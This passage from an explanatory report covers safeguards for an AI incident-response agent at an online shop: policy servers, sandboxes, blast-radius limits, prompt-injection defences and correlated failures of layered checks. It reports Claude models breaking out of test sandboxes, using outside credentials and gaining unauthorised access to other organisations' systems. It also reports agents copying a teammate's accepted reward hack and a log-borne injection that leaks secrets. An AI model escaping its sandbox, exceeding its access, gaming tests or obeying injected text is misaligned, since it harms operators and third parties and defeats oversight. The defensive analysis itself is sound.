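If each run involves one classification, a procedure that has completed exactly 50 runs can't have any disagreements, since one would lower its consistency to 98%. But a consistent procedure can still be wrong. If the model makes the same wrong classification every time and the repair happens to work anyway, the rule will preserve the mistake, and tests built from those traces will pass. Fifty runs without a failure are also compatible with a true failure rate of several percent.

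Two experiments on AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps, support waiting for more than one success before fixing a procedure. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had a model turn an agent's traces into workflows for three kinds of task, then tested each workflow on ten new cases. Workflows built from one trace solved 10, 4 and 2 cases for the three kinds of task, while those built from three traces solved all ten for each kind. With a single trace, the model treated details of the case, such as which alarm to move, as fixed parts of the procedure. Three traces were enough only because they happened to cover the variation in the new cases.

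El Yadouni and Li found that traces can lack information a workflow needs, and that recording more successful runs might not supply it. In one set, the traces showed that the agent had changed a music playlist but not whether it had added or removed the songs. Their compiler refused to produce a workflow because a wrong guess would have done the opposite of what the user wanted. At the shop, a trace that records "changed the connection limit" without the old and new values would justify the same refusal.

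Malik's system can also reverse a promotion. A circuit breaker moves a procedure back towards the agent if the procedure fails, violates a safety rule or no longer passes its tests. This happened when a firmware update changed the format of a network device's command output. The deterministic procedure could no longer read the output, so the system returned it to hybrid form, where a model could interpret the new format. After a series of clean runs, the system promoted the procedure again.

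The system detected the problem because the procedure failed outright. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have continued with the wrong values. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it, and recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously". The shop's procedures could stop whenever a value is outside its plausible range, such as an error rate above 100%.

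### The eight-month results

When Malik's system started, the agent handled almost every run. Eight months later, about 45% of runs were deterministic, 30% were hybrid and 25% were handled by the agent. The agent cost per incident had fallen by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total agent cost must have fallen by more than 40%.

The change in types alone could explain the fall in cost. If an agent run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000, the middle of Malik's ranges, the average falls from 30,000 to 8,400, or by 72%. However, the results come from one organisation, with no controlled comparison. The extra incidents may have been unusually repetitive, and model prices may have changed during the period. Malik also expects smaller savings where most incidents are new.

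Malik argues that promotion makes a procedure safer as well as cheaper, because engineers can check code before it runs and reproduce what it did. Both help, but a deterministic procedure also repeats a mistake exactly, on every device that meets its conditions. Promotion may also remove a safeguard, because a person approves write actions in an agent-run procedure, while the deterministic version relies on its code to limit the damage. Malik compares properties such as reproducibility across the three types but doesn't report how often each type caused harm.

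### Writing the code before the incident

Malik's default thresholds require at least 60 successful runs before a procedure becomes deterministic. A network with tens of thousands of incidents a month can reach 60 quickly, but if the shop had the same fault once a month, it would need five years.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, start from a written specification instead of traces. A model writes the code once, as short functions inside templates that developers have already tested. The code then has to pass four checks:

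1. A scan for security weaknesses.
2. A check of its syntax and data types.
3. A trial run in an isolated environment.
4. A comparison of its results with known correct answers.

If the code fails a check, the model tries again with the error message.

The approach succeeded on 96% of 400 tasks that involved choosing a function and its inputs, and the fourth check caught all 16 failures before deployment. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens and asking a model directly took 552 per task, so the code used fewer tokens overall after about 17 uses. The approach did better than the prewritten workflows in *AgentOrch*, but its tasks were simpler and the code had to match known answers before anyone relied on it.

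Reading messy documents still required a model. On 5,680 invoices, code alone extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly. Code that controlled the steps and called a model to read the fields reached 80.0%, the same as a model working without code to control the steps.

Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on whether someone can specify the workflow accurately. It therefore suits faults that are rare but well understood, while traces are more useful when the agent discovered the steps. When a model drafts the new runbook branch, the engineer can combine the two by basing the specification on the trace of the fraud-check investigation. The engineer still has to read the code, since the security scan missed 5 of 20 deliberately unsafe samples.

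That review costs more than it may seem. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that their workflows paid for themselves after 31 to 50 runs, counting the traces and the model's work but not a person's time. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code cost 18 cents per case. At that rate, 50 investigations would cost $9, probably less than an engineer earns in an hour. The shop has better reasons to turn an investigation into code, which responds within seconds, behaves predictably and works without a model.

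### Owners and versions

Microsoft's engineers maintain more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, according to *FixItFlow* (2026), but some common problems have no guide and some guides are out of date. Some guides are also near-duplicates, so an engineer who finds one may not know that a newer one exists. Each procedure therefore needs an owner, normally the team that runs the service, who can merge duplicates and retire old versions.

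A model can help by drafting updates. In D'Antonio and Xie's study, an agent suggested runbook changes by comparing the first advice on each ticket with what had resolved it. The runbook kept growing, but the researchers' measures showed no clear improvement in how organised or specific it was. Engineers also gave updates lower priority than live problems. Suggestions will pile up unless an owner has time set aside to review them.

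Version numbers help an owner see what a change might break. If the trace records which version of each tool and procedure ran, the shop can rerun a procedure's tests whenever one of its tools changes. A change in the log format would then make a test fail during the day instead of stopping the runbook at 20:05.

### Keeping engineers in practice

A person can be the last resort only while they still know how to investigate. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, so automation removes the easy parts of the job and can make the difficult parts harder. At the shop, the runbook would handle the familiar faults and the agent most of the unfamiliar ones. The engineer would work alone mainly on faults that neither could resolve, or during an outage.

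Bainbridge gave two reasons why an operator in that position would struggle. Knowledge of a system develops through use and becomes harder to recall without it, and an operator who has not been controlling the system lacks a current picture of what it is doing. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who takes over from an agent at 20:15 does not have that time, which is one reason to include the agent's queries and results with the alert.

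Newer evidence points the same way but is less settled. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which they found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterwards. However, only 19 doctors took part, the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and related measures did not fall significantly. The review also describes research on pilots, whose manual skills largely survived automation but whose ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next declined. The pilot research is more relevant to on-call work because diagnosis is the part an agent takes over.

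In an experiment summarised in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), school students with unrestricted access to AI did better on practice work but worse in exams taken without it. New engineers could face a similar problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people may never develop basic skills in tasks they have always delegated. Switching the agent off would not quickly solve this, because removing a system does not restore the skills it displaced (*AI Debris*, 2026). None of this evidence is about on-call engineers, so the size of the risk at the shop is unknown.

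Bainbridge's remedy was regular practice, either by controlling the real process for a short part of each shift or by using a simulator. The shop could recreate the fraud-check fault in a test copy of its system, switch off the agent, and ask an engineer who has not seen the fault to find it with the read tools. No one can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge advised teaching general strategies instead of set responses. The engineer should practise tracing dependencies and comparing current readings with those from a healthy period, and the next drill should use a different fault.

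Engineers can also practice on minor real alerts. The shop could hide the agent's report until the engineer has written down a diagnosis. This will sometimes slow the response, so the shop should not do it while checkout is failing. Drills should also include a rollback with the engineer's own account, because an expired login or a missing permission would otherwise go unnoticed until the agent was down.

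## Checking and restricting each tool call

The online shop's engineer, runbook and agent can safely share one rollback function only if the function can refuse a caller. So far the agent has had only read tools, but suppose the shop now lets it request rollbacks too. The payments team released version 88 of its service at 19:50, 15 minutes before the alert. The agent sees timeouts in the payments log, links them to the new release, and at 20:10 asks to roll back the payment service to version 87. Version 88 works correctly and the fault is still in fraud-check, but an engineer in a hurry might have made the same request.

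### Why an instruction is not a permission

The easiest safeguard to add is a line in the agent's prompt, such as "Do not roll back a service unless its latest release caused the failure." That line would not help here, because the agent has identified the release as the cause. It also would not stop a model that failed to follow it, since an instruction only changes what the model is likely to request. A permission is a condition in the software that runs the tool. The software rejects any request that fails the condition, regardless of why the model made it.

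Anthropic has tested how far a model's own restraint can substitute for a barrier by running models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a program can reach. Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

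Training therefore seems to have made a large difference, but other measures are less reassuring. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks and leaves something useful just outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest ones misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases. Reaching outside, using a file and misusing it are different acts, so these rates can't be compared directly with the 3.1%. Anthropic also designed the scenarios to be tempting, so an operations agent in ordinary use would probably break out less often.

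O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. If a model had reached outside in 30% of cases, a 96% reduction would still leave 1.2%. A team should write such instructions, but it can't treat them as a barrier.

A prompt can also be wrong about which barriers exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case of a model breaking the boundary in evaluations run inside the company's own sandbox software, but it does report several misconfigurations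 that models used. A team should therefore test what its agent can reach instead of relying on the design.

### From the request to the policy decision

The agent calls the rollback function with a service name, a version and the number of copies to change ("payments", 87, all). Code first checks that the service is on the shop's list, that the version exists, and that the number of copies doesn't exceed the number running. These checks reject invented names and vague requests such as "the previous version", but the agent's request passes because it is well formed.

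Next, the function checks who is calling. The agent needs its own account, because the engineer's account would also let it fail over the database, and the agent's actions would be recorded as the engineer's. Its credentials should expire quickly. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of safeguards into the software around an agent. Each tool requires a signed token that expires after a set time or number of uses. When an alert starts, the shop could issue a token that allows one rollback within the next 30 minutes, so a stolen token would soon be useless.

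Preferably, the agent never holds the token. Willison (2026) quotes the reasoning in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never entered it. At the shop, software outside the sandbox would attach the token after the model made its request. If the agent at PocketOS had been unable to read the file containing the token, it could not have used the token. But an identity check establishes only that the caller is the shop's agent, which can still make a bad request.

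A policy server, a separate program outside the model, then decides whether this agent may make this call now. In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small piece of software between the agent and its tools sends every call to such a server, which allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. The rules can depend on the agent's identity, the tool, its inputs and the earlier calls in the session. Earlier calls matter because two calls that are harmless separately can be harmful together, such as reading customer records and then sending a message to an outside address. The paper reports no test results.

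The server has to check every call, so permission for one rollback at 20:10 doesn't cover another at 20:12. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) takes this rule, called complete mediation, from a 1975 paper on computer security. The rollback function should also reject any request that lacks the server's approval. If only the software on the agent's side enforced the decision, an agent that could run its own commands might bypass it.

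A rule for the shop's agent could look like this:

```
for each call by the incident agent:

  if tool is metrics, logs, deployments or dependencies:   allow
  if tool is not rollback:                                 deny
  if any fact needed below is missing:                     deny
  if service is not checkout or one it depends on:         deny
  if version is not the one that ran just before:          deny
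  if the current release is over 60 minutes old:           deny
  if any agent rolled anything back in the past 30 min:    deny
  if the rollback could lose over 100 checkouts:           deny
  otherwise:                                               ask the engineer
```

The server looks up the facts itself. If it relied on the agent for the age of the release, a misled agent could supply whatever age the rule required. The server also blocks any tool that the rule doesn't name, so a new tool stays unavailable until someone allows it.

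Several people may have set policies that apply to the same call. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give a way to combine them. Each policy consists of a set of allowed resources *A*, a set of denied resources *D* and some operating limits *C*, such as a maximum number of calls. When one task gives rise to another, the new task gets

- *A*(new) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(company), so it may use only what all three allow;
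- *D*(new) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(company), so a denial by any of them is enough;
- the strictest version of each limit in *C*.

An intersection can't contain anything that is missing from one of its sets, so permissions can't grow from one task to the next. If the company denies failover to the shop's agent, the agent can't regain it by handing the job to a second agent. The proof applies only to the policy as written, so if the company allowed a service by mistake, every theorem would still hold and the service would still be exposed. Rajagopalan and Rao also report that their system detected every attack in their own tests, although Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security, develops a platform of this kind.

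### How much one rollback could damage

The agent's request meets most of the rule's conditions. Checkout depends on payments, version 87 ran just before version 88, and the release is only 20 minutes old. Nobody has rolled anything back this evening, so the request is within the rate limit. That limit is meant to stop an agent that has rolled back payments without improvement from going on to roll back checkout and then fraud-check, but it can't prevent the first mistaken rollback. It should count rollbacks by all agents together, or two agents could each use a full allowance.

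The server rejects the request because its blast radius exceeds the limit of 100 lost checkouts. Suppose the shop handles 100 checkouts a minute and payments runs as ten identical copies that share the traffic evenly. If version 87 failed completely on all ten, and it took eight minutes to notice and restore version 88, the shop would lose 800 checkouts. If it failed on only one copy, the shop would lose 80. The agent then requests the change for one copy instead.

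A better model does not reduce this number. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents gain more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine there.

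The estimate could be too low if the dependency map omits a service that also uses payments. Because it counts only lost checkouts, it also misses damage that produces no errors, such as charging a customer twice.

A dry run can find some of that damage. Code lists everything the rollback would change, without changing anything. If version 88 had started storing card details in a format that version 87 can't read, the list would show the conflict. The list has to come from the deployment software, since a model's description of what a command would do is only a prediction. A dry run can't reveal a fault that appears only under live traffic. The system may also change after the dry run finishes, so the function should confirm that version 88 is still running before it acts.

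The dry run shows no conflict. The engineer accepts the theory, as the agent did, and approves a rollback of one copy.

### Running the change and checking it

Both the agent and the change are isolated. The agent runs in a sandbox and can reach the live system only through the checked tools, and the rollback affects one copy of payments while the other nine continue as before. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic prefers fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment to relying solely on permission prompts and safeguards in the model. It still had to revise its designs after failures at the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and through outbound connections it had allowed. If the shop's agent is allowed to post to the team's chat, it can be misled into posting customer data there,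 and the sandbox won't block the post.

Code should compare the changed copy with the other nine to check whether the rollback has helped. The changed copy handles about 10 checkouts a minute, or 50 in five minutes. If the rollback has made no difference, about three of those (6%) should fail, and the chance of no failures is 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 4.5%. Timeouts tend to come in clusters, so the real chance is somewhat higher. If three checkouts fail, as many as on each of the other copies, the release was probably not the cause.

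Code then puts version 88 back on that copy. The mistake interrupted a few requests and wasted about six minutes, and the agent now has good evidence against its theory. Comparing error rates would not have found a slow fault, such as a program that gradually fills its memory, so the shop should keep watching the copy after a reported success.

### Changes that are hard or impossible to undo

A software rollback is easy to reverse because the shop keeps both versions, but this is harder with live data. Lin and colleagues' SafeHarness takes regular snapshots of the agent's environment and memory, and restores the last one if it detects an attack. Restoring the memory keeps the agent from carrying false information into the restored system. SafeHarness then disables tools, starting with the most dangerous. After one detected attack, the agent loses destructive tools, and after further attacks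 it loses network access, the ability to run programs and finally all write access. It regains one level after a run of, say, five safe actions. This keeps a false alarm from permanently disabling the agent, but an attacker who knew the number could wait until the agent regained its tools.

Restoring a whole snapshot suits a test environment that only the agent uses. In the shop's database, it would erase every order customers had placed since the snapshot. An operations agent needs to reverse its own change without affecting anyone else's, so the tool must record the old value before it writes a new one. Suppose the agent restores fraud-check's connection limit from 10 to 100. Before undoing that change, the code should check that the limit is still 100. If an engineer has since set it to 150, the code should stop and refer the decision to a person, because setting it back to 10 would overwrite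 the engineer's repair. When an agent has made several changes, reversing the latest one first is usually safest, since it may depend on the earlier ones.

Some actions are irreversible. No one can unsend an email or make a disclosed password secret again, and a refund compensates a customer without removing the original charge. Even the reversible rollback can have effects that cannot be undone. If version 87 charged some customers twice during the six minutes it ran, restoring version 88 would not return their money.

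Delay can make some of these actions reversible. Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours. The shop could similarly mark records as deleted and erase them a week later, or hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. Where delay is impossible, the safest choice is not to give the agent's account access to the tool.

### When the check itself is unavailable

The checks are programs, and they are most likely to fail during an incident. If the policy server kept its rules in the shop's main database, a database fault would disable it just when the agent wanted to repair the database. The shop has to decide beforehand what happens then:

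| Unavailable part | What the shop's software should do |
|---|---|
| Input check | Run nothing, since the check is part of the tool |
| Credential service | Issue no new tokens and let the old ones expire |
| Policy server | Refuse write actions, and allow the four read tools from a stored list |
| Rate counter | Treat the limit as already reached |
| Dependency map or traffic figures | Assume that the change could affect the whole shop, and refuse it |
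| Dry run | Refuse the agent's request and report the failure to the engineer |
| Sandbox | Do not start the agent |
| Metrics for checking the result | Start no change, and restore version 88 if one is under way |
| Stored copy of the current version | Start no change |

Refusing the agent's write actions while a check is down can delay a fix. With 100 checkouts a minute and 6% of them failing, each minute of delay loses about six sales. The engineer therefore needs a separate account that works without the policy server, with every use logged. Allowing the agent's write actions whenever a check is down would be worse, because anyone who could crash the server could then remove the restrictions.

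Checks can also refuse too many reasonable requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that people tend to avoid or disable security measures that are too burdensome. If the shop's 30-minute limit regularly blocked good repairs, somebody would eventually set it to zero. An owner should review the refusals and adjust the rule before that happens.

### Untrusted text in logs and tickets

The agent misread the timeouts on its own, but a hostile delivery note could have led it to make the same request. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets and code repositories among the material that can carry prompt injection. A support ticket at the shop, for instance, may quote an email from a stranger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that text that is harmless to a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous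 to an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

Filters that search for suspicious text catch some attacks, but attackers can rephrase. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) starts from the view that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer meaningful safety guarantees. It proposes narrower agents, constrained so that once they have read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger an action with harmful side effects.

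One way to apply the principle is to use separate models for reading and acting. At the shop, a model without any tools could read the logs and return only a service name and an error type, each from a fixed list. Code would reject anything else, and the model that requests rollbacks would receive only those two values. A hostile delivery note might still make the first model choose "payments" instead of "fraud-check", but it could not pass the second model an instruction to fail over the database. However, an unfamiliar error that fits nothing on the list would never reach the second model, and handling unfamiliar errors is the main reason to have an agent.

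Another way to check a tool call is to track where each piece of data came from. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare several defences, including CaMeL, which tracks data this way, and Progent, which relies on policies. They ask whether each defence stops outside text from choosing the agent's actions, stops private data from going to the wrong place, keeps the agent's judgement unbiased, and holds tools to their stated behaviour.

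| | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Takes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and tracks the origin of data | Checks each tool call and its inputs against written rules |
| Outside text choosing an action | Prevented | Prevented only if the rules forbid the action |
| Private data going astray | Prevented | Prevented where a rule covers the case |
| Biased judgement | Not addressed | Not addressed |
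| A tool that does more than it claims | Not addressed | Not addressed |

CaMeL gives the stronger guarantee, but it fits an investigation badly. It lets only the user's request determine the sequence of calls, so a line in the payments log can't lead the agent to examine fraud-check. Agents that followed a fixed plan did worse than freer ones in Lu and colleagues' tests of root cause analysis, so with strict separation the shop's agent would probably miss some causes. Progent leaves the agent free to investigate, but it would allow the mistaken rollback of payments if the rules permitted rolling back that service. A reasonable compromise is to let log text influence which read tool the agent uses next, but never count as authorisation for a write action.

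Biased judgement is the hardest of the four problems for a diagnostic agent. Qu and colleagues define the goal as keeping the agent's decision the same when an attacker adds something to the data that has no bearing on the right answer. They write this as *J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*), where *J* is the decision, *q* the user's question, *d* the data the agent has to read, and *δ* the attacker's addition. Suppose several customers' delivery notes complain that payments has been broken since the new release. These notes could lead the agent to blame version 88, even though it breaks no rule by reading them. Tools that detect injected instructions would find nothing, because the notes contain no instructions. The comparison of one changed copy with nine others still works, because its result depends on measured failures and not on what anybody wrote.

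Stealing data through an agent requires untrusted text, access to private data and a way to send something out, so the shop can prevent it by removing any one of them. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug a program and email a report to a colleague, and an instruction hidden in a log file makes the agent add secret settings to the report. The shop's agent has to read logs, which contain untrusted text and sometimes customer data, so the shop should remove its ability to send data out. The agent can write its report to one internal page, with no choice of recipient and no web access. This doesn't prevent a harmful rollback, which requires only untrusted text and a write tool.

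### What the protection costs

Lin and colleagues measured both the security and the lost usefulness of SafeHarness. It filters incoming text, checks each call with rules and, in doubtful cases, with a second model, and adds the expiring tokens and snapshots. They ran 200 tasks from a safety benchmark without an attack and under five kinds of attack, which included instructions in the task, instructions in tool results and false entries in the agent's history. The tools were simulations. One design was an ordinary agent loop, and another added a critic, a second agent that reviewed each action. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-Chat:

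| Protection | Agent loop: attacks that succeeded | Agent loop: attacked tasks completed safely | With critic: attacks that succeeded | With critic: attacked tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 45.6% | 39.4% | 48.1% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 38.7% | 55.7% | 29.2% | 62.3% |
| Filter on inputs and outputs | 45.0% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Pattern detection and review by a model | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.9% | 54.0% |
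| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 67.5% | 20.2% | 59.4% |

A safety policy in the prompt did better than either kind of external filter, so it is worth writing one, but it still let through more than a third of the attacks on the agent loop. SafeHarness let through about a quarter. With SafeHarness, the agent loop completed 94.3% of its tasks, compared with 95.3% without protection. SafeHarness blocked 1,152 actions in 1,200 runs of the agent loop, or about one per run.

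Adding the critic caused a larger drop in the share of tasks completed, with and without attacks, from 86.5% to 77.9%. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to blocked unsafe actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent safely completed more tasks under attack with the prompt policy alone (62.3%) than with the critic added (59.4%). SafeHarness probably blocked some harmless work too.

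A success rate of 20% to 26% would be unacceptable for an attack on the shop's database. The shop's rate could be higher or lower, because its tools and the attacks it faces differ from the benchmark's. An attacker can also try many delivery notes in an evening. SafeHarness uses a model to judge doubtful calls, and a persuasive note might mislead that model too. The shop can accept some risk of a wrong rollback on one copy of payments, because it would lose at most about 80 checkouts and code can restore the current version. The agent's account should have no permission to run a failover, because the shop should not accept the same risk there.

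## Why several safeguards can fail together

The online shop's agent can change all ten copies of payments only after its request passes a policy rule, a limit on blast radius and a trial on one copy. This defence in depth gives more protection if the layers miss different requests than if they miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of combined failure

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful actions. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another any likelier, the chance that all three miss is

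0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a misleading log that they all rely on. The chance of a combined miss becomes about

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ = 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205, or 2.05%.

The term 0.2 × 0.1 means that a shared cause makes all three layers miss together in 2% of harmful actions. The term 0.08³ covers each layer's other misses, which occur in 8% of harmful actions and are still independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The total is about twenty times 0.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

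A fourth layer with the same weakness would only lower the total from 2.05% to 2.00%, while removing the shared cause would lower it to 0.05%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which ten safety techniques each fail with a probability of 0.1 and always fail together, so the overall risk is still 0.1. A mediocre safeguard that fails in different cases from the others can therefore be worth more than a better one that fails in the same cases.

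Testing each layer separately doesn't show how many harmful requests all of them miss. Suppose the shop has 1,000 harmful requests and each layer misses 100 of them. Each layer's miss rate is 10%, whether they all miss the same 100 requests or each misses a different 100. The combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and the shop can find it only by sending the same requests through every layer and counting those that all of them miss.

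### Swiss cheese, chemical plants and 27 programs

*Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on mistakes in medicine, gives the best-known analogy for layered safety. It compares layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening at random and lining up by chance, which fits the 0.1% calculation. But Reason also described latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into a system long before an accident, such as unreliable alarms or unworkable procedures. A latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. Reason noted that a team can find and fix these conditions before anything goes wrong.

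Chemical engineers formally require protection layers to be independent. AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, describes a method that combines estimates of how often a hazardous event starts and how often each layer would fail to stop it. A layer counts only if it works independently of the other layers and of whatever started the event. Real layers often fall slightly short of this. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) lists layers that share an electricity supply, a component, or a location where one fire could destroy both. The usual rule gives such a layer no credit, which *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) calls too pessimistic, because a partly dependent layer still removes some risk.

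Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent by having several people write the same program separately and taking the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

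The programs were very reliable individually, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

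The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing the work. But Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that nobody should calculate the reliability of multiple versions by assuming that they fail independently. They did not claim that multiple versions are useless.

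### Weak second layers for an agent

An agent's safeguards can share a good deal more than an electricity supply:

| What two layers share | How one fault can defeat both at the shop |
|---|---|
| A model | The reviewer reverses caller and callee in a timeout, as the agent did |
| A log | A customer's delivery note misleads both the agent and the reviewer |
| Credentials | Someone who steals the agent's token can also record the reviewer's approval |
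| A dependency map | If the map omits a service that uses payments, both the blast-radius estimate and the choice of what to monitor are wrong |
| An author | The model that wrote the policy rules also wrote their tests, and overlooked the same case in both |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) analyses the case where one family of models builds, defends and tests a system. A flaw that these models all miss can pass through all three stages. A rule enforced by code is not necessarily independent of the model, because the model may have written it.

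The chemical engineers' requirement is useful here because it also covers the starting event. The shop's agent asked to roll back payments because it misread the payments log. A reviewer that sees only that log and the agent's report depends on the same thing that caused the mistake. The trial on one copy is a better second layer because it doesn't rely on the log.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between safeguard layers directly. The tests used 1,119 actions an agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were model judges, which read each action and gave a verdict.

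| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

When one of the two judges missed a harmful action, the other also missed it about half the time. The rules and the judge missed the same actions no more often than chance would predict.

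For each combination of safeguards, Yang also calculated how many independent layers with the same average accuracy would miss as few actions. When a referral to a person counted as a miss, four judges were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers, while the rules plus a single judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. Using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek judge overlapped with the other judges almost as much as judges from a single company overlapped with one another.

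These figures make the rules look somewhat better than they are, because their developers had tuned or patched them using many of the same cases. On another team's collection of cases, every layer missed most of the harmful actions, and the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was about midway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Nobody adapted an attack to the layers, so the results don't show how well they would hold up against an attacker.

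Yang could not determine why the judges' errors overlap. The judges may share weaknesses from training, or some cases may be hard for any judge. Estimates of how much of the overlap comes from difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer or a basic design, and also when both are accurate. As models improve, each could therefore make fewer mistakes but become less useful as a check on the others. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLMs and models built specifically for making decisions tended to be wrong on the same cases.

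There is some evidence that adding a second model to a review catches more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The mixed pair also found fewer errors than the 64% expected from independent reviewers with the same individual scores. These numbers are rough because Song matched findings to errors automatically and took the mixed pair from the best-scoring combination of runs.

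Agreement between models is thus weaker evidence than it looks. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that consistently make the same error never contradict one another, so a check for disagreement misses it. If the shop runs its agent five times and gets the same diagnosis each time, the payments log may simply have misled the agent in the same way on every run.

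### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

Agents can also pick up the same fault from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the predictions and analysis before each one. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any problem they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

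In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. These are the main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
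| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record containing a cheat that a model reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

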